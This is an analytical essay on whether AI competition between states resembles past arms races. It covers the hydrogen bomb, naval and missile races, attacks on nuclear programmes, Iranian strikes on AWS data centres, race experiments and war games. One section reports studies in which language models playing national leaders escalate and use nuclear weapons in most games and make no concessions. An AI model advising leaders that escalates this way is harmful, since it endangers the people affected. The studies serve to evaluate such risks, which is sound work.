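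Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviets. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the American weapons physicist Herbert York considers instead what the United States would have lost by waiting. He concludes that it would have lost very little, because it could have started work when it detected a Soviet test and its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

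Both could be right. If so, the advisers were wrong to hope for a joint halt but right that America could safely hold back alone. York, however, knew how the race had turned out. In 1949 nobody had a workable design, so nobody could say how long catching up would take.

The new weapons soon frightened the leaders who had them. One American test in 1954 was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Churchill told Eisenhower that four or five such bombs could obliterate several million people in London, and the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would end civilisation. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that a country using these weapons risked destroying itself. Nikita Khrushchev went home encouraged, realising that his enemies probably feared him as much as he feared them. The nuclear powers kept racing to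 build more and better weapons even though, Holloway argues, each knew by then that the others also considered nuclear war unacceptable.

### How far the case applies to AI

American intelligence overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb and underestimated the Soviet Union's. Estimates of rival AI projects could be even less accurate, because a laboratory could train a decisive system without producing any signal comparable to the fallout that an American aircraft collected five days after the first Soviet test. A pledge like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed would therefore need the kind of inspection that Baruch failed to obtain.

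Bombs also need scarce material, and Franck and colleagues thought an international board could control them by rationing uranium ore. The nearest equivalent for AI is to control advanced chips. But each new bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, and the United States had only nine bombs in 1946, too few to gain much from an early attack. The holder of a decisive AI might have thousands of copies within days.

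The US government owned the Manhattan Project, so Truman could halt the bombing with one order and Groves could keep the whole project secret. Private companies develop the leading American AI systems, although some people want a new Manhattan Project for AI. A company pays for its research partly by selling its latest models, which shows rivals what is possible. That would make it hard to follow the Chicago scientists' advice to hide a breakthrough and let others enter the race late.

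The bomb differs from AI most in the danger of losing control. Before the first test, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations convinced them that it could not. After that, the danger lay mainly in what people would do with the bomb, which could not resist being dismantled. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence about the pressure to build, keep and use a powerful technology. But it offers little evidence about whether developers would slow down if their creation might escape them, because Truman never had to weigh that risk against the fear of coming second.

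## Other arms races and attacks on weapons programmes

The atomic race ended with two large arsenals and no war between the rivals. Other races went differently, sometimes because one side dropped out and sometimes because only one was really racing.

Germany set out to challenge the British navy with fleet laws in 1898 and 1900. Britain had far more battleships, but in 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so much faster and better armed that it made older battleships largely obsolete. This eroded Britain's lead, because Germany could now start almost level in building the most important ships. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building faster and might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912, so the government ordered eight in a single year. Germany turned out to have only nine by then.

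By then Germany was giving up the naval race, because Britain could raise more money and the German army wanted funds to face France and Russia. Talks on a naval limit failed in 1912 because Germany asked for a promise of British neutrality in return, but the race slowed anyway. In 1913 the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, said he could accept ten battleships for every sixteen British ones.

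Germany could accept second place at sea because its survival depended on its army. It could also see that it was losing, since battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. A competitor that is behind in AI, expects second place to be fatal and cannot measure the gap has much less reason to drop out. Germany's withdrawal from the naval race also did not bring peace, because the competition on land continued and Germany's fear of Russia grew with it.

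### Racing against nobody

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme, much of it under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its directors defected to Britain.

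Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. The United States had really stopped, but a rival that expected cheating could explain away any lack of evidence.

The United States lost little security by stopping its biological weapons programme alone. American officials thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so two decades of Soviet work did not leave the country defenceless against Moscow. That reasoning, like York's about the hydrogen bomb, would fail for a technology that could disable the nuclear deterrent.

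The "missile gap" that Americans feared in the late 1950s was as imaginary as the hidden American germ weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, American intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The correction came too late to stop the American build-up, and the United States went on to deploy more than 1,000 long-range missiles. That October, American officials announced how far ahead they were, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff and gave him a reason to take risks. His decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year was partly an attempt to make up for the Soviet Union's real disadvantage.

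### Do arms races lead to war?

Individual cases can be chosen to suit a conclusion, so political scientists have also studied arms races statistically. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' growth rates together. A high product was meant to show that both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

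Critics found serious problems with Wallace's work. He never published the full details of his index, so others could not reproduce it. A very rapid build-up by one country could also produce a high score even if the other was hardly arming. Most of his evidence came from the world wars, and he counted each pair of enemies as a separate case, so a war between two alliances of three countries would count as nine cases.

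Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, a reply under the same main title, tried to repeat the result with a different index and disputes from 1816 to 1970. The link almost disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes, and found a link whichever she used. The table includes one of her combinations, which applies Diehl's index to a much longer list:

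| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, became wars | Other disputes | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

All three tested the number of wars observed against the number expected if arms races made no difference. In Sample's data, 31 of 257 disputes became wars, or about 12%. At that rate, the 53 disputes that followed a race should have produced six or seven wars, but they produced 14. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 if the disputes were independent, but disputes that led to the same world war were not. In Diehl's data, the 13 disputes should have produced about two wars and produced three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

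Sample's figures, the most credible of the three, suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if it follows an arms race. Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

It is harder to show that the races caused the wars, because these samples include only disputes that had already become serious. They omit any disputes that a race prevented by frightening both sides. Suppose that 100 pairs of countries race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, three of which become wars, and the others have 40 disputes, four of which become wars. Disputes between racing countries are then three times as likely to escalate to war (30% against 10%), but the racing pairs have fewer wars. This distortion, caused by how cases enter a sample, is called a selection effect. It can also understate the danger of racing if races provoke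 disputes, because the samples count only what happens afterwards.

Causation could also run in reverse, since governments that expect a war buy weapons for it. Or a territorial dispute may cause both the arms race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Even if arms races do not cause wars, the correlation is still useful as a warning sign.

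The indices are also hard to apply to AI because they measure growth in military budgets, while private companies pay for most AI development. The United States and China could be in a dangerous AI race without scoring highly on either index.

### Plans to attack, and attacks

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are more relevant to whether a government would bomb a rival's AI laboratories. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In the paper's statistical models, a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

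The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is very probably real, but its size is uncertain, since the top of that interval is more than five times the bottom. In 2020 a separate team reran the original code on the original data and got the same number, which rules out a slip in the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

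Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Individual decisions suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. In the 1980s, India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation.

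The two findings are easier to reconcile if the threat from a rival and the drawbacks of attacking it matter at different stages of a government's decision. A data set that includes seriously considered attacks counts Gandhi's cancelled raid as well as raids that went ahead, so it is good evidence about which rivals a government thinks of attacking but weaker evidence about when it orders an attack.

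Four cases fit this reading. In each, the would-be attacker had a history of violence with an authoritarian rival:

| Attacker and target | Main obstacle | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **United States and China, 1963–64** | Risk of war with a country that had a huge army | No attack |
| **Soviet Union and China, 1969** | Huge army and a few nuclear weapons | No attack |
| **Israel and Iraq, 1981** | International condemnation | Attack on one reactor |
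| **Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025** | Several sites, some deep underground, and Iranian missiles | Attack on several sites |

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann reports that the Kennedy administration's options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and striking with tactical nuclear weapons. In 1963 American diplomats sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but Soviet leaders were not interested. The following year a State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. President Johnson's advisers decided that September against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

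By 1969 China had the hydrogen bomb but few means of delivering it. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border that March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Fuhrmann holds that Moscow seriously contemplated such a strike. Moscow may also have spread these hints to frighten China into negotiating, and China agreed to talks that autumn. Either way, China's handful of bombs and very large army were enough to make an attack unattractive to a superpower.

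Israel had an easier target in 1981 than in 2025. Iraq's programme depended on a single reactor, Osirak, and Iraq was already at war with Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. Iran in 2025 had many more facilities and a large stock of missiles. But Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah in 2024, so it could expect fewer losses and less retaliation from an attack.

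The contrast suggests that states consider an attack when they fear a rival's weapon, and carry it out when they expect the consequences to be tolerable. Four selected cases cannot prove this, and leaders' beliefs about the weapon also mattered. If Johnson's advisers had thought that a Chinese bomb would allow China to dominate the world, they might have accepted much worse consequences. The record is reassuring about the risk of the United States and China attacking each other's AI projects, chiefly because both can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. States have rarely attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival. One exception is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's Dimona site during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

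### How much time an attack buys

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Attacks during a war achieved less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. Allied bombers hit a Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 and set production back by a few months, but Germany had decided more than a year earlier against a serious effort to build a bomb.

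Attackers also tend to choose targets they can destroy, so even a modest average delay may overstate how well attacks work. A government that bombed a widely dispersed programme should expect a shorter delay than Israel gained by destroying one building.

What Israel gained by bombing the Osirak reactor is disputed. The strike destroyed the reactor, but France had built it for civilian research, international inspectors monitored it, and it was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. According to the Modern War Institute, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability, and the Gulf War stopped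 it.

No single figure for the delay makes sense, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. The raid may have delayed Saddam by years if he would have sought the bomb anyway, but it may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer if he would otherwise have hesitated. Supporters of such strikes have a better example in Syria. Israel destroyed an unfinished Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria bulldozed the remains and is not known to have built another.

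Before June 2025, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb if it chose to. After Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment plants, the estimate rose to between nine months and a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The attacks added about six months to the estimate. Two months of renewed war from February 2026 did not change it, partly because American forces mostly hit conventional military targets.

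These figures measure the time from a decision to build a bomb, so they are not forecasts of when Iran will have one. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that neither American nor Israeli intelligence had suggested before the June attack that Iran had made that decision. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that some of the argument over the strikes' results came from mixing up different questions. The US Defense Intelligence Agency first assessed that the strikes had set the programme back by "maybe a few months", while Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. Both could be right, because Iran might make a bomb from uranium it had already enriched without rebuilding everything it had lost.

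That uranium is now the main problem. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to near weapons grade, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Before the attack, inspectors visited Iran's nuclear facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 they still could not say where the material was. Iran let them into its Bushehr power plant that September, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they had no access to any other facility. The attack delayed the programme by about six months, but it also left the attackers unable to track it for at least seventeen months. The killing of Iranian scientists may have slowed it further, though nobody outside Iran can measure by how much.

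Attacking a rival's AI programme would be difficult for a similar reason. An attacker can destroy buildings and chips, but a state can copy a model's weights and move them more easily than 440 kilograms of uranium. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came well before the nuclear threat was imminent, when they were hardest to justify under international law. With AI, the evidence for an attack would also be weakest at an early stage, because a project that is years from a breakthrough looks much like any other data centre.

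### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the company. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, judged this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

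The attack disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explains that such sites are vulnerable because they are large and easy to see, and their cooling units and generators stand in the open. An attacker can shut down a data centre by destroying the chillers, without hitting any computers. Fences and guards, the usual protection, are useless against drones.

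The damage lasted much longer than the first reports implied. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. In Bahrain it lost one zone in March and another in April, which was more than its services could withstand. In September it said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere before the April failure, but AWS found no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain.

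So drones could put commercial data centres out of action for at least half a year, but much of their work continued after moving elsewhere. A government trying to stop a rival's AI project would face the same problem unless it hit most of the places the project could move to. The UAE is now considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant sites for a major AI project, which would give it protection similar to what RAND recommends.

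The strikes provide much less evidence about why a state would attack AI infrastructure. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks. But Fars is close to one of the combatants and made the claim after the strikes, and Bahrain was the only one of the three sites that Iran did not hit directly. AWS declined to comment, and Kahn could not establish whether the attacks had affected any military computing.

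In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's cloud region there had already been unavailable to customers for about three months, so a further strike may have had mainly propaganda value.

Even if the Fars statement is accurate, it describes an attack on systems that Iran thought were helping its enemies in a war already under way. Iran gave no sign of trying to prevent a future AI breakthrough. It also hit facilities in two small states without nuclear weapons while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing its territory. A government deciding in peacetime whether to bomb data centres in the United States or China would have far more to lose.

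## Experiments and war games

Experimenters can change the conditions of a rivalry on a small scale and observe what happens. They cannot do this with historical cases, for example by rerunning 1946 with a larger American arsenal or 1981 with a better-protected Iraqi reactor.

### An AI race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of strangers played online as companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

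Unsafe moves created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The rules imply these expected earnings, in points, for a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
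|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair of cautious players did much better than a pair of reckless ones. But a player who made a single Unsafe move against a cautious rival finished half a step ahead and took the whole prize, at a risk of 10% or less. The incentive to make one Unsafe move was therefore almost as strong at the highest risk level as at the lowest.

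Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time on average, and their taste for risk made no detectable difference.

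Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that players did not behave as the original model had predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People therefore seemed to distinguish a small danger from a large one, but not one large danger from another.

The paper takes its title from a result found in an exploratory search through 2,888 decisions by 338 players. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move was Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. But the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance gives odds only about 1.3 times as high. If the rival's moves made no difference, an effect that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

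The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those behind were slightly less likely to choose it again, according to the estimates.

The rules could also explain this behaviour more simply than fear does. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payment for Unsafe moves at no risk. In a real AI race, a government that is losing could still be harmed by its own carelessly built system.

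In this experiment, a disaster harmed only the winner who had taken the risks, whereas in most of the race models it harms everyone. The results therefore cannot show whether people would be more careful if their mistakes could ruin their rivals too. There was also no comparison group that developed the technology alone, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the extra money.

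The tentative finding that players copied each other is the most useful one for governments. If a study designed to test this finding confirms it, that would support the models that run over time, in which a state is more willing to hold back when it can see its rival doing so.

### Pressing the button first

A simpler game isolates the fear of being attacked. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave two strangers 1,500 yen each and a button on a computer screen. If neither pressed it within a minute, both kept their money. If one player pressed first, that player lost 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. The attacker gained no money, so the only material benefit of attacking was to prevent an attack by the other player.

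Almost half the players attacked when both players in a pair could strike. In a second version, only one player in each pair had a working button, and one person out of 26 used it. The versions differed only in whether the other side could strike, so this is good evidence that most attackers acted out of fear, not spite. Simunovic stresses in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that the players had no reasonable grounds to expect an attack, because not attacking was most profitable for both.

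However, attacking can become the more profitable choice once enough people are afraid. If both players press, only the faster one's attack counts. For two equally fast players, the payments imply that pressing is the better bet if the other is more than about 18% likely to press. Almost half of all players pressed, so those who attacked were right to be afraid. Yet everyone would have been better off if nobody had pressed, which is the same trap as in a coordination game.

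In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) repeated the game with a smaller possible loss. Players started with 1,000 yen and could lose 500, which raises the break-even point to about 33%. Of the 176 students, 19% attacked. The lower rate fits the idea that a smaller first-strike advantage makes attacks less likely, though different students played the two versions, years apart.

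The researchers also expected that people might be quicker to attack an outsider, but they found no clear evidence of this. They divided students into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In 2017 the attack rate was 19% against members of either group. In the earlier experiment it was 29% against a player's own group and 32% against the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

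In *War or Peace?*, Americans were less willing to strike Chinese players after positive media portrayals of economic ties between the two countries, and more willing after negative ones. The positive portrayals did not change how they treated Japanese players. Participants also thought they were unlikely to strike anyone who could not strike them, whether Chinese or Japanese. Public descriptions of a rival may therefore affect how threatening its capabilities seem, even when those capabilities stay the same.

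These games probably exaggerate how easily governments would panic. Fearon argued that two governments caught in a spiral of mutual fear could talk their way out of it, but the players could not talk. Nearly all the attackers in the first experiment pressed within a second of the start, so they barely had time to think. The games are better models of two automated cyber defences than of two cabinets, so a government that delegated its response to machines would make its situation more like the players'.

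The version with one working button resembles a monopoly on a decisive weapon, and the players who had the monopoly almost never used it. This result is mildly reassuring about attacks made out of spite, but it provides little evidence about preventive attacks, because the defenceless player could never acquire a button later and so posed no future threat.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

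*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested bargaining when one side will become weaker. In each pair of students, one proposed how to divide a dollar and the other accepted or refused. After a refusal, both paid 20 cents and a lottery decided who would receive the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The student who could refuse had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30% from the second round onwards, so refusing the first offer was equivalent to a preventive war.

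The experiment varied how much the future mattered. After each round, the chance of another was 70% for half of the 72 students and 30% for the other half.

With a 70% chance of another round, a game lasts 3.3 rounds on average, and fighting at once is worth about $2.13 to the declining player. Accepting peace is worth at most $1.56, because even if the rising player hands over the whole first dollar, the declining player can expect only 24 cents a round after that. Fearon's theory therefore predicts that the declining player will refuse every first offer. With a 30% chance of another round, later rounds matter so little that an offer of 73 cents should keep the peace.

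Tingley had the students play the whole set of games twice. By the second time, they had moved towards the theory's predictions:

| | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| **Students refused, all first offers** | 51% | 63% |
| **Students refused, first offers of 70 cents or more** | 35% | 61% |

The difference for all offers could be chance (p = 0.08 on a test for an increase only). The difference for generous offers is much more convincing, with a less than 1% probability of arising by chance. In the first set of games, before the students had much practice, the two groups refused almost the same share of all offers. In an independent laboratory test by McBride and Skaperdas (2009), a longer future also made conflict more likely.

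This supports the conclusion of Powell's model that patience can encourage war. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future usually helps cooperation because each side can punish the other for cheating. Here, a longer future gave the declining player more to lose by waiting.

But the students refused about half of all first offers even when, in theory, a fair-sized offer should have kept the peace. One reason is that proposers offered too little, averaging 63 cents when they needed to offer 73. A government facing a rising rival could likewise receive an offer too small to accept, although a larger one would have prevented a war.

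Tingley's students also knew exactly when the balance would shift and by how much. The experiment shows that people can follow the logic of preventive war when the rules spell it out, but not how often leaders would believe they were in such a situation, which is the harder question for AI. Fighting cost each side only 20 cents, so the experiment also cannot show how leaders would weigh the possible destruction of their cities.

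### War games with people

War games let experienced people respond to a much more detailed situation than experiments do. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the US government's most senior security officials and recommend a response to a new development in AI. One participant plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion, so the players have to argue for their options in a realistic setting rather than just choose one.

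Two companion reports share the main title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of another called Robot Insurgency. RAND designs each scenario to be both an acute crisis for the United States and a step towards a world transformed by AI.

The designers of such a game tell players that AI will be transformative and that the warning signs amount to a crisis, which settles much of the debate before anyone makes a decision. Burdette and Demelash found that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders already hold beliefs of this kind. If players recommend drastic action, the result shows what people might do once they believe that AGI will be decisive, but not how likely they are to believe it.

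The players also form a single American committee. The Chinese government is part of the scenario, and no team plays it, so there are no Chinese players to become frightened by what the Americans do.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, gives competing governments and companies to different players. In 2025, its facilitators published lessons from 43 games. They found that races were destabilising, and that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete. This resembles the coordination game. However, the designers decide what each advance in AI makes possible and how dangerous it is. A game in which uncontrolled AI causes catastrophes will tend to reward players who cooperate to prevent them.

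Even a well-designed war game provides weak statistical evidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that war games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds and moods. If four randomly sampled groups of officials all recommended the same response, the true share of such groups that would recommend it could still plausibly be as low as 40%.

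War on the Rocks adds that games strongly bias players towards action. People who have given up a day to manage a crisis want to do something, whereas a real government can wait for more intelligence or leave a problem to its successor. War games therefore probably overstate how often a frightened government would strike or launch a crash programme. They are better at revealing practical gaps, such as an option that every group wants but no agency has prepared.

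### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have replaced human players with large language models, which can play many games cheaply and write down their reasoning. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign policy decision-makers for invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, and some entered arms races.

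In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

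The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two occurred when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model made a concession, although eight of the listed options were concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

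GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. The deadline resembles the pressure on a state whose advantage is about to expire, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

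Several of these games involved a rising power and a declining one. Payne finds that in every such game the models reasoned about windows of opportunity and the need to act before the balance shifted, and counts this as strong support for the theory of preventive war. But the instructions had told a model playing the rising power that the opportunity "may not come again", and the models quoted the phrase as a reason to attack, so they did not arrive at the logic of preventive war independently. Their training data also includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, so they may be repeating the theory the games are meant to test.

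Every game in the simulation produced a winner, and most ended in a knockout, whereas real crises often end in a compromise that both governments can present as a success. Players who expect a winner and a loser have less reason to make the first concession.

The results look very different when models answer single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the details and collected 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats of nuclear use were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

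The two studies' rates differ partly because one counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use, which is half the share Payne observed. The rest of the gap presumably reflects differences in the models and the situations, since Payne's players had a contest to win and opponents who kept escalating.

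Jensen and colleagues also asked how strongly a state should intervene against another country's nuclear programme, the closest parallel in these studies to attacking a rival's AI laboratories. No model chose the strongest option more than 9% of the time, and most answers chose a moderate option. Historically, too, states have often considered attacking nuclear programmes but seldom done it. But the models may have learned that history, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence.

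The models' recommendations varied widely with details that should matter little to a good strategist. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives only one of two fictional countries nuclear weapons and varies only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, which is harder to defend because the language advisers speak should not affect whether a country uses its nuclear monopoly.

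These simulations are therefore weak evidence about human leaders. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, whereas no government has used one since 1945. Payne suggests two explanations. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and the difference may also reflect the human record, which is short and includes no war between great powers with nuclear weapons. The few direct comparisons favour the first explanation. Payne cites an earlier game about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts.

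The simulations are more informative about the models, which governments are beginning to use for military analysis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence which options leaders are shown. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, so a leader's staff could get different advice by asking the same question twice.

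## The United States, China and the AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies have far more at stake than players in a game, so they provide better evidence of how a rival affects a holder's choices, more through their actions than their statements.

### American slogans and American chips

Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. They also quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump repeated a version of it after meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Taken literally, the slogan means AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage.

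The US government has not acted as if it fully believed this. It has not taken control of AI development, as it did with the atomic bomb. Its main tool against China has been export controls on chips, which it has loosened and tightened as its wider relations with China changed.

Shortly before a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, The Next Web reported. The total could reach about 750,000 chips, but none had shipped by the end of the summit. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States kept strict controls on the best AI chips and the machines needed to make them, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths until November. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department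 extended its rules to Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

A government certain that the winner would take everything would probably not offer its rival 750,000 chips, even second-tier ones. The US government is also made up of officials with different preferences, whereas the models treat it as a single player. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged differences with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions before playing them down in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

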